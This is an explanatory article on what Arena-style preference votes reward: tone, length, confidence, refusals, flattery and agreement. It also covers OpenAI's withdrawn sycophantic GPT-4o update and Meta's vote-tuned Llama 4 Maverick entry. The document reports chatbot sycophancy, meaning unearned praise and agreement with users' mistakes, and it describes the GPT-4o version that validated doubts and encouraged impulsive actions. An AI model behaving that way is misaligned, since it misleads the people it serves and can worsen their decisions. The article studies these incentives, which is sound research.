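Emojis made practically no difference to votes once the regression included tone. This doesn't settle whether voters like them, because emojis and cheerfulness tend to appear together, and the estimated effect of tone may include the effect of emojis. LMArena's example of a very positive answer is full of emojis.

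LMArena also ran the regression without length and formatting. The weight on a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, and the penalty for a neutral tone grew from 0.026 to 0.046. LMArena interpreted this as evidence that positive tone has a strong effect even without formatting. It is more likely that the tone weights included some of the effect of length, as the formatting weights did in 2024 when LMSYS left length out. The regression with all the features, where the tone effects were smaller, is the stricter test.

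### Win rates by tone

The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw results. The next table shows how often answers in each tone beat neutral and negative ones. The two sides' percentages add up to 100, so LMArena must have left out ties or split them.

| Tone | Won against neutral (%) | Won against negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64 | 78 |
| Positive | 59 | 71 |
| Neutral | – | 64 |
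| Negative | 36 | – |
| Very negative | 54 | 65 |

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 98 Arena points, more than five times the 18 points estimated above. The raw win rates do not control for answer length or for which model wrote the answer, and the better models of early 2025 may also have been more cheerful.

The same problem affects LMArena's report that sentiment control lowered Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. Compared with the uncorrected ranking, those shifts also include the effect of correcting for length and formatting, which probably accounts for most of the change.

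Caoui finds an effect in the same direction in a regression that controls for the models' benchmark scores. Voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative ones. Voters therefore seem to have a small preference for a positive tone, though stronger models may differ in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

### Corrections, insults and roasts

LMArena published one example answer for each tone, and these make the labels harder to trust. In the "very negative" example, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot replied that this had never happened, explained that nobody can move a country, and called the question nonsense. Calling it nonsense is brusque, but the rest of the reply correctly answers a question with a false premise.

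In the "negative" example, a user posed a riddle asking how many sisters a girl named Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot told the user that they didn't need to say Sally was a girl, then answered seven. The correct answer is one. A voter who marked this response down may have disliked the scolding, the wrong answer or both.

The "very negative" label therefore covers answers that push back as well as rude ones, including rudeness the user wanted. Users sometimes ask chatbots to "roast" them and prefer the one that does, which is how LMArena explains the surprising 54% win rate of very negative answers against neutral ones.

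Because of this mixture, the votes don't show whether voters punish or reward a chatbot for correcting them. The near-zero weight on a very negative tone could mean that voters are indifferent to it, but it could equally mean that wins by requested roasts cancel out losses by unwelcome corrections. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate labels for whether an answer contradicts the user, whether it is right to do so, and whether it is rude.

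The "very positive" example has a similar problem. The chatbot was asked which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk, and it named James Dean and added emojis, anecdotes and a list of sources. The right answer is probably William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and kept Dobermans. Someone who didn't know that might have voted for the answer because of its cheerful tone, or because of its many convincing details.

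### Measuring narrower traits

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the single scale from negative to positive with 40 traits, including politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. They took 10,000 English conversations from the Arena's 100k set. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the one that showed more of a trait, or neither if it did not apply. The researchers compared these choices with the votes.

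Their measure, called strength, is a product of two numbers:

strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (agreement − 0.5)/0.5

Agreement is the share of decisive battles won by the answer with more of the trait. Random voting would produce 50% agreement, so κ (kappa) is 0 at that level, 1 if the answer with more of the trait always wins, and −1 if it always loses. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other.

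For example, one answer was more confident than the other in 43% of pairs, and the more confident one won about 61.5% of the decisive battles among them. That gives a κ of 0.23 and a strength of 0.10. The table shows the main results for the Arena, with approximate win rates calculated from κ.

| The answer with more of this trait | Strength | Pairs it separates (%) | Wins, without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
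| Structured formatting | 0.17 | 71 | 62 |
| Length | 0.16 | 96 | 58 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | 30 | 68 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 43 | 62 |
| Admitted uncertainty | −0.05 | 27 | 41 |
| Refusal | −0.05 | 7 | 13 |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 | 11 | 17 |

Refusal has a strength of only −0.05 because the two answers differed on it in just 7% of pairs, and strength is κ (−0.75) multiplied by that share. In those pairs, the answer that refused more won only about one decisive battle in eight, close to the 14% Pasch found for ethical refusals. Admitting uncertainty has the same strength because it loses far fewer votes each time, but answers differ on it in about four times as many pairs.

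Strength therefore indicates how much a trait shapes the votes as a whole, but it is a poor guide to how voters react when they meet that trait. Findeis and colleagues chose it to keep rare traits from topping the list. If traits were ranked by κ alone, offensiveness would be the trait that Arena voters reward most, because the more offensive answer won about 87% of decisive battles. The two answers differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, and in many of those the user had presumably asked for something offensive.

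None of these figures control for answer length or for which model wrote the answer, so they don't separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together. Answers that the AI judge considered more correct also tended to be longer, better structured and more confident. Voters may have preferred confident answers because they liked the tone, or because those answers were more often correct.

The AI labels are also more reliable for some traits than for others. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand for ten of the traits. When the researchers and the AI both judged that a trait applied, they picked the same answer every time for refusal and 84% of the time for confidence, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Guessing would give 50%. Because the factual correctness label is weak, the finding that voters reward correct answers is better read as a preference for answers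 that look correct to an AI judge.

### Expert and non-expert judges

If voters are swayed by style because they can't judge the content, style should sway experts less than non-experts. Findeis and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs of answers. Two experts, two non-experts and an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had each chosen between the answers in every pair. The table averages the two sets of choices in each human group.

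| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Formal language | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts rewarded the same traits as everyone else, but somewhat less. Their preference for longer answers was about a sixth weaker than that of non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges follow simpler rules of thumb, which would explain the difference. Even so, most of the preference for longer answers would remain if experts replaced the public.

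### Warmth depends on the setting

The traits closest to warmth had little effect on Arena votes. The next table compares three datasets. Its win rates are again approximate, calculated from κ and excluding ties.

| The answer with more of this trait | Arena (%) | MultiPref (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 51 | 71 | 63 |
| Friendliness | 53 | 71 | 62 |
| Enthusiasm | 59 | 73 | 56 |
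| Casual language | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Confidence | 62 | 65 | 61 |
| Admitted uncertainty | 41 | 53 | 48 |

On the Arena, the more polite answer won about half the time. In PRISM's conversations on contested subjects it won 63% of the time, and participants also preferred formal to casual language. Someone discussing abortion with a chatbot may well value courtesy more than someone who wants a program fixed. But the Arena and PRISM differ in their participants as well as their prompts, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

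Enthusiasm did better than politeness on the Arena, but the two answers differed in enthusiasm in only 18% of pairs, so its strength was only 0.03. This fits the small weight LMArena found for a very positive tone.

The κ for confidence varied less across the three datasets than that of any other trait, so people seem to prefer confident answers in quite different settings. The penalty for admitting uncertainty was clear on the Arena but close to zero in the other two datasets. A chatbot could therefore lose Arena votes by admitting doubts that other people would accept, although an uncertain answer may also lose because the competing answer was better informed.

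### How the models' tone has changed

Findeis and colleagues used the same method to track chatbots' personalities over about a year. They gave each model 500 prompts from the Arena data and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. Here a positive strength means the model shows more of a trait than GPT-4o, and a negative strength means it shows less.

Google's models changed most in warmth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much friendlier than GPT-4o (strength 0.48) and complimented users' questions far more often (0.55). In Gemini 3 Pro, both differences had gone (−0.10 and −0.03). Recent models from all three companies complimented users about as often as GPT-4o did.

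OpenAI's models were the least stable overall. For each of 40 traits, the researchers took the largest difference between any two models from the same company. These differences averaged 0.26 for OpenAI and 0.13 for both Google and Anthropic. Much of OpenAI's change was in length and formatting. GPT-5 Chat wrote more than GPT-4o (0.23), and GPT-5.1 Chat wrote far less (−0.85).

GPT-5.1 Chat also scored as less friendly than its predecessor, although OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default" in its release note, which Caoui quotes. Short answers leave less room for friendly phrases, which may explain the lower score.

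The researchers repeated the labelling with Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether a Gemini judge favours Gemini models. The table shows how the two judges rated some of the models.

| Model | Friendliness, Gemini judge | Friendliness, Claude judge | Confidence, Gemini judge | Confidence, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
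| GPT-5 Chat | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The judges roughly agree about which models stand out on friendliness, but they can reach opposite results on confidence. The Gemini judge rated GPT-5.1 Chat the least confident model in the table, while the Claude judge rated it the most confident.

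Answer length might explain that case, but favouritism towards a judge's own model family can't, since neither judge comes from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 Chat wrote the shortest answers of these models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the longest, and the Gemini judge put them at opposite ends for confidence. The Gemini judge may rate full explanations as more confident, while the Claude judge may give more credit to blunt statements.

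The Arena result for confidence comes from the Gemini judge's labels. If that judge tends to label longer answers as more confident, some of the apparent preference for confidence is voters' known preference for longer answers. Repeating the analysis with the Claude judge's labels, and controlling for length, would show how much of the preference for confidence remains.

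## Do voters reward flattery and agreement?

Friendliness, flattery and agreement don't always occur together in a chatbot's replies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A chatbot that replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" both praises the user and agrees with a mistake. It could instead praise the user but give the right answer, or accept the mistake without praise. It could also say "Happy to check that! It's 6", which is friendly but neither flattering nor wrong.

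Sycophancy includes unearned praise and false agreement, but not warmth. Agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it, so a chatbot that confirms that 18 − 12 = 6 isn't being sycophantic. Praise and false agreement seem to be separate inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues could adjust a model's internal activity to make it praise users more without accepting more of their mistakes, and could also do the reverse. We therefore can't infer how voters react to agreement from a study of praise.

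### Agreement in Arena votes

LMArena's tone labels put justified corrections and insults in the same category. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured agreement separately, using 12,759 Arena votes on conversations in which the user made a claim. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each claim as accurate, wrong, disputed, unsupported or impossible to check. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said.

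The researchers counted an answer as wrongly agreeing if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and as wrongly pushing back if it strongly challenged a valid one. The table gives percentages of all these battles, except in the last column, which leaves out battles where the two answers were alike in this respect.

| What the answer did | Only or mainly the winner (%) | Only or mainly the loser (%) | Wins when the answers differed (%) |
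|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed more with the user | 28.4 | 19.8 | 59 |
| Wrongly agreed | 10.9 | 8.8 | 55 |
| Wrongly pushed back | 2.2 | 6.3 | 26 |

Voters modestly preferred the more agreeable answer, but the two answers were equally agreeable in just over half of the battles. Answers that wrongly agreed with the user had only a slight advantage, while answers that disputed something the user had got right lost about three times in four. Voters therefore seem to dislike being wrongly corrected much more than they like being wrongly agreed with.

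These figures don't control for answer length or for which model wrote the answer. A chatbot that disputes a correct claim is probably weak in other ways, which would exaggerate the penalty for pushing back. Weak chatbots may also accept more of users' mistakes, in which case their other faults would lower the measured advantage of agreeing, and the true figure would be above 55%.

The preference for agreement also depended on the claim. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are among the datasets that Movva and colleagues also used to study refusals.

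| The user's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Accurate, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people often prefer agreement when it is appropriate, which weakens the idea that human feedback generally teaches chatbots to flatter. This conclusion fits Community Alignment better than the Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for users who were wrong.

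The 23-point gap is uncertain, though. The paper says only that each of these groups had more than 100 battles, and with 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Conversations also contained two or three claims on average, and the analysis appears to classify each conversation by its worst claim, so the wrong claim may not have been the moral one. Some of the "challenges" may also have been refusals or lectures in response to distasteful requests, and Arena voters strongly dislike both for other reasons.

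When users were wrong but seemed open to disagreement, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often, by 3.5 points. When users were right but seemed closed to disagreement, the more agreeable answer had a 22-point advantage. At least some voters appear willing to accept a correction if they were looking for one.

With two other AI judges, the overall Arena gaps were 9 and 10 points, close to the original 8.6. But across the Arena and HH-RLHF, any two judges gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random errors in these verdicts usually make a real preference look smaller.

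In 2024, Sharma and colleagues showed that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. A later study, ELEPHANT, found a slight preference for sycophancy in four preference datasets.

### Flattery in HUMAINE

HUMAINE, the Prolific study in which wordier answers had no advantage, measures something closer to praise. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Prolific pays participants £9 an hour and recruits them from 22 groups based on age, ethnicity and politics in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant chooses a topic and writes messages that go to two chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, participants compare the chatbots on task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust and safety, then choose an overall winner or declare a tie.

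The conversations, like the voters, differ from the Arena's. In the 2026 paper, 72% of conversations were requests for information, about 11% for personal advice and only 2.4% for technical help. A chatbot has more opportunity to flatter someone who asks for personal advice than someone who needs a program fixed.

By June 2026, Prolific had collected 50,769 votes from 23,707 people on 51 models, counting only votes with a clear winner. Its AI judge scored the conversations for sycophancy and for how well the chatbot achieved the user's goal, which Prolific calls substance. Prolific describes the sycophancy score as a measure of ungrounded praise, but interprets the result as people rewarding agreement. The score doesn't separate praise from agreement or record whether the user was wrong.

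The table shows how a lead of one standard deviation in each score changed the odds of winning. The last column converts the adjusted odds ratio into a win rate between two otherwise equal chatbots, without ties.

| Score | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength | Wins in an even match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53 |

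An example shows why the effect of sycophancy can shrink so much. Suppose a strong chatbot beats a weak one in 60% of battles, whether or not it flatters the user, and gives the more flattering answer in 85 battles out of 100. It wins 51 of those 85. In the other 15, the weak chatbot is more flattering and wins 6. The more flattering answer therefore wins 57 of the 100 battles, which is odds of 1.33 to 1, even though flattery changed no votes.

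We can remove this illusion by comparing the strong chatbot's record with and without extra flattery. The chatbot wins 60% either way, so the adjusted odds ratio is 1. In HUMAINE the adjusted figure was 1.12, which suggests that voters slightly preferred the more flattering answer when the models were the same.

Adjusting for model strength lowers the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.12, which implies that the models voters generally preferred also tended to score higher for sycophancy. Prolific instead attributes about 60% of the unadjusted effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation can't be right, because if weak models flattered more, their losses would make flattery look less successful, and adjusting for strength would raise the odds ratio. The fall is also hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that flattering models are near the bottom of its ranking, and the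 published summary doesn't contain enough detail to resolve the conflict.

### Do wins on substance outnumber wins on flattery?

Prolific also counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which the less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1.

This ratio leaves out most of the votes. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6% towards 9%, while taste wins' lead over cheap wins fell from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If those contests are the cheap wins, then taste wins made up roughly 15% to 17% of votes, and three-quarters of votes belonged to neither group, including those for answers that were both more effective and more flattering. The ratio would also have fallen to about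 1.7 to 1 by 2026.

Prolific attributes the fall to models becoming more alike in substance, so that length or flattery decides more battles. That is plausible, and it would mean that flattery can become more important in close contests even if voters' taste for it stays the same.

All of these results depend on how well an AI judge can recognise substance and flattery. If it measures substance more accurately than flattery, flattery will look less important than it is. The scale may also be coarse. In Petrova and colleagues' analysis, the judge gave 93% of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for achieving the user's goal, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers. Prolific has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to research participants and benefits from evidence that they judge well.

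### How could a small reward change every model?

To see how much flattery affects its ranking, Prolific recalculated the scores with the effects of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence removed. The new order had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, but no other model in the new top ten moved more than three places.

Prolific argues that flattery is a bigger problem for training than for ranking. With an odds ratio of 1.12, a chatbot that became one standard deviation more flattering would gain about 20 points on its rivals on the Arena's scale. If every chatbot became more flattering by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so a leaderboard might not show the shift.

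A reward model trained on the votes would learn to score flattering answers slightly higher. Unless its developers adjusted for which chatbot wrote each answer, it would learn the larger, unadjusted association. Since a chatbot can add a compliment to almost any answer, training it on those scores could change its replies to many prompts, even if the increase in score was small.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed this kind of build-up in a small Llama model. They trained some versions with AI judges that graded answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained others to favour the opposite values. After 10 training steps, the first group wrongly agreed 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%).

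The rewards in that experiment were based on instructions given to AI judges, not on human votes, and the researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that training can amplify a small incentive, but not how much flattery would result from training on Arena votes.

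Newer models do not seem to be more sycophantic than older ones, which suggests that developers are not all following the votes towards flattery. Prolific found a correlation of only about 0.01 between how recently a model had joined HUMAINE and how sycophantic it was. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards sycophancy.

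So the drift Prolific warns about had not appeared by mid-2026. The incentive may still exist without causing a drift, because developers can work against it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, were among the models whose winning answers in HUMAINE were least sycophantic.

Preference training may also contribute less to sycophancy than Prolific's argument suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. A model learns first from large amounts of text, then from sample answers to instructions, and finally from choices between answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before the final stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. The final stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

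This is good evidence that votes aren't the only cause of flattery, but they could still contribute. Larger chatbots trained partly on human preferences wrote many of the sample answers, so the smaller models could have learned some of their flattery from those answers. Yang and colleagues also tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### The GPT-4o rollback

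In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a conspicuously sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

The update made several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

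The tests before release also looked good. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the existing version, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it. The company decided that the positive user results outweighed the experts' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

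The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The feedback in this episode came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters, so it isn't evidence that Arena votes made GPT-4o sycophantic. It does show that relying on approval ratings can lead a developer to a result it didn't want. Thumbs ratings also differ from Arena battles because users rate one answer from a chatbot they know instead of comparing answers from two anonymous ones.

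OpenAI has not published results from a training run without the thumbs reward, so its explanation is an informed judgement, not a tested result. In response, it planned to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

### Do people choose a more flattering chatbot?

In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people discussed personal situations with three unnamed chatbots built on the same underlying model. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

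The three chatbots had identical instructions about tone and formatting, so this result reflects affirmation more than friendliness. People who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment by the same team, people rated an affirming chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical information.

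Earlier experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), also found that participants preferred affirmation, rating sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a dispute, so the higher-rated answers were not necessarily better for them.

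However, more flattery does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers left one version unchanged, told another to put accuracy before agreement, and made the other two more sycophantic.

On average, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary version. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, the accuracy-first chatbot gave correct answers 82% of the time after repeated pressure to change its answers, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

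The accuracy-first instructions may also have made the chatbot sound colder. Naveed and Fain did not vary warmth separately from agreement, so the chatbot's low ratings may reflect its tone rather than its disagreement. Participants discussed opinions, not the factual questions from the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods over correct answers.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy could make a chatbot less popular. In their study, 1,500 participants made decisions about such things as investments, forecasts and sharing money. Some used an ordinary chatbot and others a more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

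These results are compatible if people want some affirmation but already get enough from ordinary chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with ones designed to stay impartial or argue, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already favoured the user's side. The task probably matters too. Someone describing a personal problem may want understanding, while someone making an investment needs useful advice.

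Most Arena battles are between ordinary chatbots, which probably differ less in flattery than the versions in these experiments. So flattery may have little effect on Arena votes, even if people strongly prefer an ordinary chatbot to one that constantly challenges them.

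## What happened with Meta's Llama 4 entry in 2025?

Most chatbots on the Arena differ only moderately in style. In spring 2025, Meta entered one whose style was very different, a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. It ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

### The launch

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on 5 April 2025. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is the chess rating system that the Arena's scale imitates. The score of 1417 was above GPT-4o's and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

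Meta's sentence paired the cost of one model with the score of another. The word "experimental" was a hint, and small print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality" (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*). But heise online found no statement that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers soon found that the downloadable version of Maverick behaved differently from the one on the Arena, even when they used the standing instructions Meta recommended. The downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

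On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, both answers and the votes. It also added the public version to the site. By 12 April the public version had enough votes to be ranked, and The Decoder reported that it was 32nd.

The drop of 30 places probably makes the gap look larger than it was. The Decoder noted that many models had nearly equal scores, and that some older ones ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A modest difference in score could therefore lower a model by many places in the middle of the list.

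### Meta's explanation and the Arena's

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions of its models, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta also said it had never hidden what kind of version this was. The name on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, partly supports this because it labels the model as experimental. Meta did test many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that it had tested before the launch.

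Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. He also said that people were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly. He expected this to take several days to fix.

The second point cannot explain why the two versions differed, since Meta had tuned one of them for chat. It could explain some of the public version's low rank, because the Arena collected those votes in the first week after the launch, but it is unclear how much.

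In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena blamed Meta, whose reading of the rules "did not match what we expect". The Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It promised to update its rules to prevent the same confusion in future.

### What the rules allowed

Under the May 2024 rules (LMSYS, 2024), a model could appear on the public leaderboard if outsiders could download it, connect their own software to it, or use it as an online service. Developers could also test unreleased models under an alias, but the Arena reported those results only to the developer and then removed the model. The rules did not mention customised versions, and heise online noted that nothing specifically forbade them.

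On a plain reading, though, the experimental Maverick did not belong on the public list unless Meta was offering that version in its own services. Meta gave the Arena a model that outsiders could not download, and the Arena published its score. Meta's announcement was misleading, but the Arena could have prevented the problem by asking whether the entry was the same model Meta had released.

The Arena's present rules deal with this directly. By 30 April 2026, the version published by Arena let a developer have a score listed at launch, before the model was available elsewhere, only under these conditions:

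- The developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.
- It keeps the model available to the Arena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, the Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. When a developer releases a model it tested under an alias, the Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

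A later revision of the rules may have closed a smaller gap. The April 2026 rules let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. A system prompt can make a chatbot chattier or more cheerful without changing the model. The newer text, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer contains the sentence that let developers choose one.

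None of these rules stops a developer from tuning a model to win votes. Meta could have complied with all of them by releasing the chat version.

### How different were the two versions?

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues measured the difference between the experimental and public versions. The experimental version was no longer available, so they used its answers from battles the Arena had published. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had an AI judge compare each pair of answers on their list of personality traits.

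The results use the same strength measure as the analysis of Arena votes. Here, strength is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of a trait, minus the share in which the public version did. The table lists the five traits with the highest strength and the five with the lowest.

| Trait | Strength of the experimental version |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.97 |
| Bold and italics | 0.96 |
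| Enthusiasm | 0.95 |
| Actively engaging the user | 0.95 |
| Personal pronouns (I, we, you) | 0.94 |
| Admitted uncertainty | −0.03 |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Following the requested format | −0.14 |
| Formal language | −0.37 |
| Conciseness | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 for length means that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It was more enthusiastic in at least 95%. These are very large differences for two versions of one model. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stood out for friendliness, had a strength of only 0.48 on that trait relative to GPT-4o.

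Arena voters had rewarded several of these traits the year before, including length, structured formatting, enthusiasm and casual language. The experimental version's answers were nearly always longer and more enthusiastic than the public version's, with more bold text, and their language was usually no more formal. They were also slightly less likely to sound avoidant, a trait voters disliked.

The −0.14 for following the requested format suggests that the tuning may have made the model worse at this. The difference was modest, and the judge probably saw none in most pairs. Someone chatting for fun may not mind asking for a single word and getting it inside a cheerful paragraph, but a program that expects one word will fail. This could be one reason Meta released the plainer version to developers, though Meta has not said so.

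The AI judge does not seem to have rated the experimental version as much less accurate. Findeis and colleagues tested factual correctness in their study of votes, and it is not among the bottom five traits here, where the smallest gap was only −0.03. This is weak evidence, because the AI labels for correctness were unreliable.

### How much of the lead did the corrections detect?

Style control was already available as an option in April 2025. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307, according to The Decoder. The fall of three places is a safer measure of how much style had helped than the 110-point drop from 1417, because switching on style control can shift every score on the list.

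A fair test of style control would compare both versions' corrected scores. If the versions differed only in length and formatting, a perfect correction would give them the same score. But the public version's 32nd place was probably uncorrected, since style control did not become the default until May. Its plainer answers might have ranked higher with the correction on, so the gap between fifth and 32nd place may overstate how much of the difference style control missed.

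The correction will probably fall short for an entry like this one because it measures relative length, which rises more and more slowly as an answer grows. As a rough illustration, with the 2024 weight on length and a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer twice as long as its rival loses 48 points, one four times as long loses 87, and one eight times as long loses 112. The correction for formatting is even more limited, since an answer with ten headers loses no more points against a plain answer than an answer with one header does.

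The deduction is also based on how much length and formatting affected votes across all the chatbots on the site. If a model's answers are nearly always long and lively, they vary too little to show how voters react to its style, so the correction has to assume that voters value that style as much as they value the milder styles of other models.

Sentiment control probably detected little more. LMArena reported that the experimental Maverick also dropped under that correction, but the drop included the effect of length and formatting. The weights on tone and emojis were so small that even an entry that gushed in every answer would have dropped only slightly because of them.

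Neither correction covers actively engaging the user, personal pronouns or casual language, so these may explain some of the lead that remained after correction. Better content may also explain some of it, since the tuning could have made the answers more helpful.

### What a former Meta scientist said later

Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving to start his own company that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", LeCun said (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*).

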